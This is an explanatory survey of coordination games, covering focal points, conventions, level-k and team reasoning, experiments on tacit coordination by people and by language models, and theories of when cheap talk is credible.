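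Harsanyi and Selten's theory ignores how strategies are labeled, so when two players try to make the same choice between heads and tails, it has each of them toss a coin, and they match half the time. Schelling thought that mathematics could not replace evidence about what people notice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) quotes his comparison with humor, in which he says that logic alone cannot show that people will laugh at a joke. Harsanyi and Selten could reply that a theory based on labels gives no answer until someone finds out what the players notice, and that the answer may differ between groups. Schelling accepted this and considered equilibrium selection partly a job for experimental psychology.

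### Precedent and convention

An option can also stand out because it worked last time. The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody called. The residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would call back, though the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

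For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in people's behavior in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. All this is common knowledge, and some other regularity could have served the same purpose. Nobody has to propose or agree to a convention, so Lewis could use the concept to explain how words get their meanings without assuming that people already had a language in which to agree on them.

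In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden traces many of the key ideas to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In Hume's best-known example, two people rowing a boat fall into the same rhythm without promising each other anything.

Players who rely on precedent must still work out which rule to follow, because one event fits many rules. Suppose the couple in the battle of the sexes went to the ballet last week. Their rule could be "always go to the ballet", "take turns", or "whoever had the harder week decides". Under the first rule they would go to the ballet again, and under the second they would go to the boxing match. They will meet only if the same rule seems natural to both, so precedent also relies on salience.

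A convention can also preserve a bad equilibrium, as happened to some groups in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's median-effort game.

### How players describe their options

Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, from the early 1990s, explains how a label can change the game players think they are playing. A frame is the set of features a player uses to describe the options, and players can only carry out plans they can describe.

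Suppose two people each choose one of ten blocks and win a prize worth 1 if they choose the same one. Nine blocks are blue and one is red. A player who thinks of them only as blocks can do no better than to take one at random, which succeeds one time in ten. A player who notices the colors has two new plans, "take the red one" and "take a blue one". If both players notice the colors, their expected payoffs are:

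| | Red | A blue one |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A blue one | 0, 0 | 1/9, 1/9 |

Unlike the ten blocks, the two plans are not equally good. The players now face a Hi-Lo game, and both do better in the equilibrium where they plan to take the red block.

A rare feature is useful only if the other player notices it, so a more common feature that everyone sees can be a better clue. Suppose two people try to pick the same block from a set of two red and eight blue blocks. One blue block has an unusual grain, which each person notices with probability v. If both pick a red block at random, they match half the time. A player who notices the grain and picks that block matches with probability v, provided the other player also picks it whenever they notice it. So the grain is the better clue only if v is above 1/2.

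Applying the theory requires knowing what people notice, which depends on the players and the setting. A player who looks closely enough will find something unique about every block: one is the leftmost, another has a scratch, and a third is closest to the door. The player then has no reason to choose one of the ten blocks over another, unless some of these features are more likely than others to occur to the partner.

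### Reasoning from what first comes to mind

Even if both players notice the red block, each still needs a reason to expect the other to take it. Level-k models supply one by assuming that strategic thinking starts from a guess about instinctive behavior. *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008) describes a version in which a level-0 player follows instinct, a level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player a best reply to level 1, and so on.

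Suppose a level-0 player takes the red block 20% of the time and each blue block about 9% of the time. Red is then the best reply, so level-1 players always take it. Level-2 players expect this and also take red, as do players at all higher levels, so a mild instinctive preference leads to perfect coordination among everyone above level 0. According to Crawford, most people are at levels 1 and 2, with perhaps some at level 3. Very few are at level 0, which mainly describes how players imagine each other.

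The model can also explain what people do when one player wants to avoid a match. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller had people play hide-and-seek with four boxes in a row, labeled A, B, A and A. The hider put a prize in one box, and the seeker opened one. In the only equilibrium, both choose every box with equal probability, and the seeker succeeds 25% of the time. In the experiment, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, the only A not at an end, and seekers found the prize 32% of the time.

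Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explain this by assuming that players are instinctively drawn to B, for its label, and to the two ends, for their position. Level-1 hiders avoid these boxes and choose the middle A. Level-2 seekers expect this and look there. Level-1 seekers look in B or one of the ends, and level-2 hiders choose the middle A only some of the time. With an estimated 19% of players at level 1, 32% at level 2 and the rest at levels 3 and 4, the model reproduces both the popularity of the middle box and its greater popularity among seekers. This popularity cannot come from players trying to agree on a box, since hiders and seekers have opposite interests.

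### Whether a rational player has a reason to choose it

Team reasoning explains the choice of the red block differently. The players choose it because "take the red one" is the best plan for the pair, and neither needs an instinctive preference for red.

Level-k theory and team reasoning can predict different choices when the option that stands out is unattractive. Suppose the options are labelled "win champagne", "win chocolate", "win money", "win nothing" and "win a trophy", but players earn the same prize whichever option they match on. Hardly anyone would choose "win nothing" on instinct, so a level-1 player avoids it and probably chooses "win money". Two team reasoners could choose "win nothing" because it is the only option without a reward, or they could reason that the most desirable option is the easiest to agree on. Team reasoning therefore needs its own account of which plans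 come to mind.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that salience gives a perfectly rational player no reason to choose the salient option. If the players know only that they are both perfectly rational, their reasoning is as circular as in any Hi-Lo game. Lewis's answer was that people tend to choose what stands out when they have no better reason, and that they know this about each other.

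This answer is enough for an individual who cares only about winning the prize. If the partner is even slightly more likely to take the red block than any other, taking it is the best reply, because the prize is the same for every block. A stag hunter, by contrast, has to be at least 87.5% sure that the partner will also hunt stag. But the justification for choosing red depends on a fact about human psychology, not on rationality alone, so two reasoners without human instincts could not use it unless they had some other shared tendency. Team reasoning does not depend on this fact, but it requires both players to think as members of a team.

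A third explanation is that a player may treat the partner's two plans as equally likely, as in Hi-Lo games. Choosing red then succeeds with probability 1/2, and choosing any particular blue block succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed games in which this reasoning and team reasoning lead to different choices. Their results were inconsistent with players choosing best replies to a partner who is equally likely to do anything.

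### Picking, guessing and coordinating

In 1994, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested whether people answer differently when they are trying to match someone else's answer. One group of 88 people picked an answer to each question. Another group of 90 earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The table shows the most common answer in each group.

| Question | Picking | Coordinating |
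|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Any color | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Any boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Any British town or city | York (16%) | London (56%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

Coordinators agreed much more often than pickers. For some questions, such as boys' names, they converged on the answer that was already most popular among pickers, and for others they moved to a different one. A coordinator who knew how people pick, and expected the partner to pick the same way, would have said 7 and blue. Most coordinators seem to have looked for an answer that was easier to single out, such as the first number. But they may have been wrong about what people pick, so the experiment does not show whether they used level-k reasoning or team reasoning.

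In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used three tasks to distinguish level-k reasoning from team reasoning. Some people picked an option, some guessed what a picker had chosen, and some tried to choose the same option as a partner who was trying to do the same. A level-1 coordinator treats the partner as a picker, and so faces the same problem as a guesser. Players at higher levels follow the level-1 choice. Level-k theory therefore predicts that coordinators will mostly choose what guessers choose. Team reasoners can instead converge on an option that few people would pick or guess.

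To compare the groups, researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two different people chosen at random from a group gave the same answer. If n people answer, and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum is over all the options. For example, if seven people out of ten say heads and three say tails, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 0.53. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives the normalized index. This is about 1 if people choose at random and equals the number of options if they all agree.

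Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, with 14 questions in each. The averages below come from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026).

| Normalized index | Picking | Guessing | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, guessers agreed little more than pickers did, but coordinators agreed far more. Coordinators also chose a different kind of answer, often the only option that lacked a property the others shared. These results support team reasoning. In Nottingham, guessers already showed most of the increase in agreement, as level-k reasoning predicts. One Nottingham question used the five prizes described above, and both guessers and coordinators overwhelmingly chose "win money". Another listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada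 and Ontario. Ontario is the only one outside the United States, but both groups favored Florida.

Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context. Guessing what others like is an easy way to coordinate when one option is an obvious favorite, but players have more reason to look for the odd one out when there isn't one.

### When the players' interests conflict

All these games pay both players the same at every equilibrium. Schelling also tried a version of heads or tails in which player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both called heads, and the reverse if both called tails. This is a battle of the sexes game with familiar labels. Sixteen of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players still called heads, which gives a 58% chance of a match, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. The B players who called heads were accepting the smaller prize, but heads was the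 best reply to the A players' choices.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even a tiny conflict of interest can remove most of this advantage. Pairs of students each chose X or Y and earned nothing if they chose differently. The researchers told players in the instructions (*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*) that matching was in both their interests. The first amount in each cell below is the first player's.

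| Both choose X | Both choose Y | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The last game is the battle of the sexes from the running example, with every payoff multiplied by five. Its mixed equilibrium gives a match 44% of the time, and the labels barely improved on that rate. When the payoffs differed by only ten cents, players matched less often than they would have by tossing coins.

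In the $6 version, a first player does better with X if the second player chooses it with probability above 6/11, or about 55%. In the $10 version, the threshold is 67%. When the payoffs were equal, 76% of players chose X, so X would have remained the best reply in every version if expectations had stayed the same. The unequal payoffs must therefore have changed what players expected of each other or how they thought about the problem.

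Crawford and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that a level-0 player is drawn to the larger payoff instead of the label. Suppose this player chooses their own favorite with probability 0.52. With a ten-cent difference, a level-1 first player expects 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 from X, the second player's favorite, and 5.10 × 0.48 = $2.45 from Y, their own. Level-1 players therefore choose the other player's favorite, and two of them fail to coordinate. With a one-dollar difference, Y is worth 6 × 0.48 = $2.88, more than X, so level-1 players choose their own favorite and again fail to coordinate. Level-2 players do the opposite in each case. If most people are at level 1, the model matches the results, including the reversal between ten cents and a dollar.

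Larger prizes don't restore the effect of the labels when payoffs are unequal. In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made players more likely to choose the salient option when payoffs were equal, but did not change the coordination rate when they were unequal. That rate stayed close to what both the mixed equilibrium and Crawford and colleagues' model predict. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that people reason as a team more in symmetric games than in asymmetric ones.

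Some other clues work better when players' interests conflict. In 2013, Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui used a "bargaining table", a board with a base for each player and discs worth money. The two players separately claim discs, and if both claim the same one, neither earns anything. The discs' positions don't affect the payoffs, but players tended to claim those nearest their own base. This helped them coordinate even when one player got more than the other, though less than when their interests didn't conflict. Distance may work better than the letter X because it suggests who should get which disc, much as people treat things near them as their own.

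In a later version of the game, closeness can help two players agree on how to divide the discs on a nine-by-nine board. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. In one layout, the discs are worth 12 in total, and assigning each disc to the closer player gives both of them 6. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. Every way of dividing the discs is a pure equilibrium, so with five discs there are 2⁵ = 32.

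Aharon and colleagues recalculated the results of ten such layouts, using choices that Dor Mizrahi, Inon Zuckerman and Ilan Laufer had collected from 93 students. Pairs of students earned an average total of 51.5. Replacing one student with a program that always followed the closeness rule raised that average to 65.6 or 75.7, depending on which seat the program took. The students evidently used this rule often enough for a partner to benefit from following it exactly.

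But a program that claimed every disc earned 37.5, compared with 31.7 for the closeness rule in the same seat, while its student partner lost 11.1. Because the penalty is small, claiming a disc raises a player's expected earnings whenever the partner gives it up with probability above 1/7. The closeness rule is therefore safe only against a partner who is almost certain to follow it too. If both players claim every disc, their combined total falls to −41.6.

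### Tacit coordination by language models

Language models have learned from human writing, so they may have picked up some of the associations that make an option stand out to people. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. Their main analysis covers seven with downloadable weights: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options.

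When the answers of all seven models were pooled, the models agreed more than people did when picking. When guessing and coordinating, they did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models from the same family agree more with each other, as measured by normalized indexes. The culture prompt tells the model that it and its partner are in the city where the original participants were.

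| Task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
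| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models' lead at picking is less impressive than it looks, because pickers are not trying to agree and 90 answers from one model are more alike than answers from 90 people. The models also tended to choose whichever option came first. If each of the three orders began with a different option, a model that always chose the first would score about 1.6 on a five-option question, well above the human average, even if salience had no effect on its choices.

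The models did worst on questions where people had a clear favorite. Among five times of the week, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the list with Florida and Ontario, the models mostly took the first option. On the list of prizes, nearly all people chose money when coordinating, and they scored 4.33 out of 5. The models' most common choice was chocolate, and they scored 2.71.

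GPT-oss can work at low, medium or high reasoning effort, but its scores did not reliably improve with more effort and sometimes fell. The larger GPT-oss model often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option anyway, which does not help if the partner sees the options in a different order. A model that reasons longer can also find too many ways for an option to be special. Among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, the year 2000 stands out to most people, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. In Bacharach's terms, 1979 is unique in a frame that few human partners would use.

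The culture prompt raised the models' scores to the human level or above. On the question about times of the week, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 when coordinating. The prompt did not help with Florida, and at high reasoning effort it sometimes backfired. The larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham's football club won the English league. The ordinary instructions described the partner as another language model, while the culture prompt described a human from Nottingham, so either the mention of culture or the switch to a human partner could account for part of the improvement.

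A model with a high coordination score would not necessarily match a person. Another prompt, which recommended choosing the option most different from the others, led the models to choose Ontario. Their coordination score was 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but people had mostly chosen Florida. On the list of prizes, the same prompt led models toward "win nothing", while people chose money.

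Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. With the ordinary instructions, the normalized coordination index was 0.54 lower in the mixed group than among people alone in Amsterdam, and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced the loss to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The prompt to choose the most different option eliminated the loss in Amsterdam, where people often looked for the odd one out, but increased it to 1.04 in Nottingham, where they did not.

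## When a stated intention can be believed

Focal points help people who cannot talk, but most people who want to meet can tell each other where they are going. Talking can also lead to a better choice than the one that stands out. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two colleagues who want to eat together in a small town. They get 3 each if they meet at any of three good restaurants, but 1 each if they meet at the diner by the railway station, which is the focal point. If neither says anything, they may well end up at the diner, but if one says "I'm off to the second restaurant", they can both get 3.

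Economists call such remarks cheap talk because they don't directly affect payoffs, aren't binding and can't be verified. The speaker can say one thing and do another, so talk helps only if the listener has a reason to believe it.

### Why talk removes no equilibrium

Suppose the first hunter in the stag hunt can say "I will hunt stag" or "I will hunt rabbits" before both choose. If the second hunter will hunt rabbits whatever the first says, the first should hunt rabbits too, and it makes no difference which message the first sends. If the message has no connection with what the first hunter will do, the second has no reason to listen. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so both hunting rabbits is still an equilibrium. Game theorists call this babbling. Every equilibrium of every game survives the addition of talk in the same way.

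Equilibrium also does not determine what words mean. In the meeting game, the friends would meet just as reliably if both used "station" to mean the library and "library" to mean the station.

Farrell and Rabin answer that people who share a language do not behave like this. Listeners start from the usual meaning of a remark, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They may doubt "I'm going to the station" if the speaker has a motive to lie, but they will not treat it as noise merely because the words could have meant something else. Like Lewis's claim that people tend to choose what stands out, this is a claim about human habits and does not follow from rationality alone.

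### Two tests of credibility

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a stated intention that the listener understands. The intention is self-committing if a speaker who is believed would want to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, express both tests in symbols. Let u(a, c) be the speaker's payoff when the speaker does a and the listener does c, and let b(a) be the listener's best reply to a. "I will do a" is self-committing if

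u(a, b(a)) > u(a′, b(a)) for every alternative a′.

In games without ties, this means that a and b(a) form a strict equilibrium. Baliga and Morris apply the self-signaling test to the game as a whole, requiring that

u(a, b(a)) > u(a, c) for every a and every c other than b(a).

The speaker wants the listener to make the best reply to whatever the speaker plans to do, and so has no reason to mislead.

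The table applies the tests to four games. The prisoner's dilemma is Farrell and Rabin's version, in which two partners each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If their choices differ, the one who chose low gets 8 and the other gets 5.

| Message | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting game: "I'm going to the station" | Yes. If the listener goes there, the speaker gets 1 at the station and 0 at the library. | Yes. A speaker bound for the library gets 0 if the listener goes to the station and 1 if not. |
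| Battle of the sexes, first player: "I'm going to the ballet" | Yes. If the listener goes there, the speaker gets 2 at the ballet and 0 at the boxing match. | Yes. A speaker bound for the boxing match gets 0 if the listener goes to the ballet and 1 if not. |
| Stag hunt: "I will hunt stag" | Yes. If the listener hunts stag, the speaker gets 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits. | No. A speaker who plans to hunt rabbits gets 8 if the listener hunts stag and 7 if not. |
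| Prisoner's dilemma: "I will choose high effort" | No. Low effort pays the speaker more whatever the listener does. | No. A speaker who plans low effort gets 8 if the listener chooses high and 6 if not. |

In the meeting game, one remark is enough for the players to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, a single speaker can name their own favorite event and expect the other to come. Talk is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, because a listener who believed a promise of high effort would still choose low effort. In the stag hunt, a stated intention to hunt stag meets one test of credibility but not the other, and theorists disagree about whether it should be believed.

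### Aumann's argument

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann argued that talk should make no difference in the stag hunt. Each hunter wants the partner to hunt stag, even when planning to hunt rabbits, because a rabbit hunter gets 8 instead of 7 if the partner hunts stag. Hunters with either plan will therefore say "I will hunt stag" if there is any chance of persuading the partner, so the partner learns nothing from the statement. A partner who thought stag 60% likely beforehand should still think so, and that is well below the 87.5% needed to justify hunting stag.

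A mutual promise is no more credible, because each hunter would have made it whatever they planned to do. Aumann, in a passage quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Robin Clark (2013), in *Trust and Risk in Games of Partial Information*, compares the listener to someone told that an investment will bring a fabulous return. The claim may be true, but the person making it would say the same if it were false.

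The hunter who lies in this argument is not necessarily out to cheat. Let r be the probability that the partner will hunt stag after hearing "stag", and suppose that the partner will certainly hunt rabbits after hearing "rabbits". The speaker has three plans worth considering:

- Say "rabbits" and hunt rabbits, for a payoff of 7.
- Say "stag" and hunt rabbits, for an expected payoff of 8r + 7(1 − r) = 7 + r.
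- Say "stag" and hunt stag, for an expected payoff of 9r.

Lying is the best plan whenever r is above 0 but below 7/8. At r = 1/2, for example, lying yields 7.5, compared with 7 for admitting to hunting rabbits and 4.5 for hunting stag. But a speaker who is sure that the partner will respond to the promise does best by keeping it, so hunters lie because they doubt that the partner will trust them.

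Aumann's argument also depends on the payoff to a lone rabbit hunter. If it were 7 instead of 8, a hunter who planned to hunt rabbits would get 7 whatever the partner did and would gain nothing by lying. Clark and colleagues point out that the argument does not apply to such games, although they look almost the same and have the same two pure equilibria.

### Farrell's reply

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that it matters whether the hunter chooses the message or the action first. If the hunter has already decided to hunt rabbits, saying "stag" does the hunter no harm and may help, so Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling in that case. If the hunter speaks first, the hunter has no plan yet for the message to hide. After saying "stag", the hunter chooses what to hunt by considering whether the partner will believe it. A hunter who expects to be believed will hunt stag, so the partner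 is right to believe the message.

Both trust and distrust of the message can be self-fulfilling. A hunter who expects the partner to ignore the message will hunt rabbits, and the partner is then right to have ignored it. Talk therefore replaces the choice between stag and rabbits with a choice between trusting the message and ignoring it, which is another game with two equilibria. Aumann is right that the payoffs alone give the partner no reason to trust the message, but he goes too far if he means that a rational partner must ignore it.

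Farrell's point about timing is also hard to state in standard game theory, where a strategy covers both the message and the action. The partner cannot see when the speaker decided how to act, so it should not matter whether that decision came before or after the message. Yet Charness found in an experiment that the order affected what people did. To represent this effect, Zultan (2013) models the speaker as two separate selves, one that acts and one that sends the message.

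Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, makes the disagreement more precise by building a shared language into the rules. The listener may ignore a message or take it literally, but may not take it to mean the opposite. Lo then repeatedly deletes every strategy that is weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. When the first player speaks in the battle of the sexes, three rounds are enough:

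1. A speaker who is going to the boxing match never gains by saying "ballet" and loses if the listener takes it literally. The same holds for saying "boxing" and going to the ballet, so only true messages remain.
2. The listener knows this and takes every message literally.
3. The speaker says "ballet", and both go there.

In the stag hunt, the first round deletes every strategy that involves saying "rabbits", because "stag" is at least as good a message whatever the speaker plans to hunt. The listener then always hears "stag" and can't tell what the speaker will do. No further strategies can be deleted, so all four combinations of stag and rabbits remain possible. This supports Aumann's claim that talk cannot guarantee the better equilibrium, although the players may still reach it.

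Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would do "a good deal" to get the hunters to choose the stag. They point to competition law, which discourages rival firms from discussing prices. "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" fails the self-signaling test because each firm wants its rival to produce less, whatever its own plans. Regulators would have no reason to worry about such invitations if they had no effect.

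### When the speaker has private information

So far, the listener has known the speaker's payoffs and doubted only the speaker's plans. Baliga and Morris study what happens when the payoffs are also in doubt. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Each earns 100 from its investment only if both invest, and its payoff also changes by x whenever the other invests. Both firms know that the second firm's cost is 90. The first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. If its cost is 110, it will never invest.

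If the firms cannot communicate, neither invests. Even if the first firm always invested when its cost was low, the second would lose an average of 10 by investing, because it would gain 10 with probability 4/5 and lose 90 with probability 1/5.

The first firm may now announce its cost. If x = −1, a high-cost firm loses 1 when the other invests, so it admits that its cost is high. A low-cost firm also tells the truth, and both firms then invest. If x = 1, a high-cost firm gains 1 when the other invests, so it would also claim to have low costs. The second firm can then no longer tell the two types apart, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium, even though joint investment would pay each low-cost firm 11 instead of the 9 it pays when x = −1.

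Aumann's conclusion follows here without any special assumptions about how people interpret words. Baliga and Morris prove it more generally for cases where only the speaker has private information, the listener has two options, and the speaker always wants the listener to choose the same one. If one message made the listener more likely to choose that option, every speaker would send that message.

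The result does not carry over directly to hunters who know each other's payoffs. Talk fails in the example because the first firm is too likely to have a high cost. If the second firm were more than 90% sure that the first firm's cost was low, and expected a low-cost firm to invest, it would be willing to invest without any talk. In the ordinary stag hunt, everyone knows that neither hunter is committed to hunting rabbits, so the only obstacle to hunting stag is doubt about the other's plans.

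Talk can also work again if both firms have private costs and both speak. In another of Baliga and Morris's examples, x = 1 and each firm's cost is 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Firms with a cost of 90 send one message, and the rest send another. The first message gives a 1/3 chance that the other firm will invest and the second gives a 1/2 chance, but when both firms send the first, each is certain that the other will invest. A firm with a cost of 90 values this certainty, because it should invest only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will. A firm with a cost of 110 will not invest anyway and just wants the higher chance. All the firms want the other to invest, but they send different messages because they differ in how sure they need to be.

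### When both players talk at once

A single speaker can settle the battle of the sexes, but in real couples both people talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analyzes a similar conflict between two firms considering a market with room for only one. The firms announce their plans at the same time, carry them out if they are compatible, and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium.

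With the payoffs of the running example, each player either insists on their own favorite event or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, they go to the insisting player's favorite, for payoffs of 2 and 1. If both insist or both give way, they have no agreement, and the mixed equilibrium gives each an expected 2/3. Let q be the probability that the other player insists. Insisting then yields

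2(1 − q) + (2/3)q,

and giving way yields

q + (2/3)(1 − q).

The two are equal when q = 4/5. Each player then expects 14/15, or about 0.933, compared with 0.667 without talk.

With two rounds of talk, players who fail to agree in the first round still have the second, so their expected payoff after that failure is 14/15 instead of 2/3. Each player now insists in the first round with probability 16/17, and the expected payoff at the start is 254/255, or about 0.996.

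| Rounds of talk | Probability of insisting in the first round | Expected payoff | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.667 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.933 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 0.996 | 66.4% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.99998 | 66.7% |

If d is the amount by which the expected payoff falls short of 1, another round reduces d to d²/(1 + 2d). The shortfall goes from 1/3 to 1/15, then to 1/255 and 1/65,535, so the expected payoff quickly approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The chance of meeting never exceeds 2/3. With more rounds left, a player has less to lose by insisting now, so the players spend most of the extra time arguing. A couple who took turns choosing would always meet and average 1.5 each.

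Farrell found that talk cannot produce complete coordination if players' interests conflict even slightly, but a small conflict causes only a small loss. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment included a game in which a match pays one player $5.10 and the other $5. For that game, Farrell's calculation gives an expected payoff approaching $5 and a chance of matching approaching 99%. With no conflict, players who name places at random until they agree halve the risk of failure with each round.

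Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell's result requires a firm that stays out to gain when its rival enters. A firm outside a market would ordinarily earn nothing whether or not its rival enters, so it would have no reason to give way. The assumption is natural for a couple who want to spend the evening together, but less so for competing firms.

In 1994, Rabin proved a more general limit on how badly talk can turn out. According to Farrell and Rabin, if there are enough rounds of talk, each player expects at least as much in every plausible equilibrium as in the other player's favorite Nash equilibrium, because a player can always give up and say "You choose". In the battle of the sexes, a player gets 1 in the other's favorite equilibrium, so the equilibrium in Farrell's calculation approaches the worst result that Rabin's theorem allows. In the stag hunt, each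 player gets 9 in the equilibrium both prefer, so the same bound would lead them to hunt the stag. But this assumes that players believe self-committing statements, which Aumann disputes.

Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, reaches an even more optimistic conclusion by letting the conversation go on without end. An announcement is credible if it is a near-best reply either to what everyone currently expects of the other player or to what that player has credibly announced so far. Each credible announcement slightly shifts expectations. If the conversation settles down, it does so at a Nash equilibrium, and players who talk sensibly reach an efficient one. The model rules out babbling by assuming that players cannot ignore credible announcements, so it shows what trusting listeners could achieve without explaining why they would trust.

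### How messages reassure

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, attribute the value of communication to players' doubts about each other's reasoning. In one of their games, the first player can choose Low and get 10 for certain, or choose High and get 11 if the second player also chooses High but 0 if not. The second player always does better with High. If it were common knowledge that both were rational, both would choose High without communicating. But choosing High risks 10 to gain 1, so the first player should do it only if at least 10/11 sure that the second has understood the game. Hearing the second player say "I will choose High" would reassure the first player.

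To represent such doubts, Ellingsen and Östling use a level-k model in which level-0 players choose at random instead of favoring whatever stands out. Players at every level tell the truth when they see no advantage in lying. Level-0 players see none because they do not understand the game, so they tell the truth, and level-1 players therefore believe what they hear.

Without communication, level-1 players hunt rabbits because that is the best reply to a partner who chooses at random, and higher levels hunt rabbits because they expect their partner to do so. If one hunter can speak, a level-1 speaker still expects the listener to choose at random, so says "rabbits" and hunts them. A level-2 speaker expects the listener to believe the message, so says "stag" and hunts stag. A level-2 listener wrongly attributes this message to an honest level-0 speaker, but still responds by hunting stag.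 Higher levels behave like level 2.

If both hunters speak at once, level-1 players do not know what they will do until they hear the other's message, so they say "stag" or "rabbits" at random and then hunt whatever the other named. Players at level 2 and above say "stag" and hunt stag. Two level-1 players are equally likely to reach each of the four outcomes, so their average payoff is 6. Any other pair hunts stag together.

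Suppose a fraction p of the players are at level 1 and nobody is at level 0. With one speaker, both players get 7 if the speaker is at level 1 and 9 otherwise, which averages 9 − 2p. With two speakers, the average is 6 if both are at level 1 and 9 otherwise, which gives 9 − 3p² overall. Two-way talk is better if p is below 2/3. It lets a hunter at level 2 or above reassure a level-1 partner who would otherwise lead them both to the rabbits.

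The same reasoning extends to the minimum-effort game, where the lowest effort in a group determines everyone's reward. If everyone announces an effort, level-1 players match the lowest announcement. More sophisticated players therefore announce the highest effort and also match the lowest announcement. If nobody is at level 0 or 1, the whole group chooses the highest effort. But if even one member has to stay silent, a level-1 player can no longer predict the minimum, and the reasoning that leads more sophisticated players to the highest effort no longer holds.

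The level-k model implausibly predicts that a level-2 hunter who says "stag" and hears "rabbits" will still hunt stag, assuming that the partner is at level 1 and will follow the "stag" message. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, level-2 hunters also allow for level-0 partners, so they take "rabbits" more seriously and usually respond to it.

### When talk does harm

Two-way talk can confuse players who would have coordinated without it. In a Hi-Lo game, where matching on High pays both players more than matching on Low, two level-1 players both choose High if they cannot talk. If both can talk, each sends a random message and then follows the other's, so they fail to match half the time.

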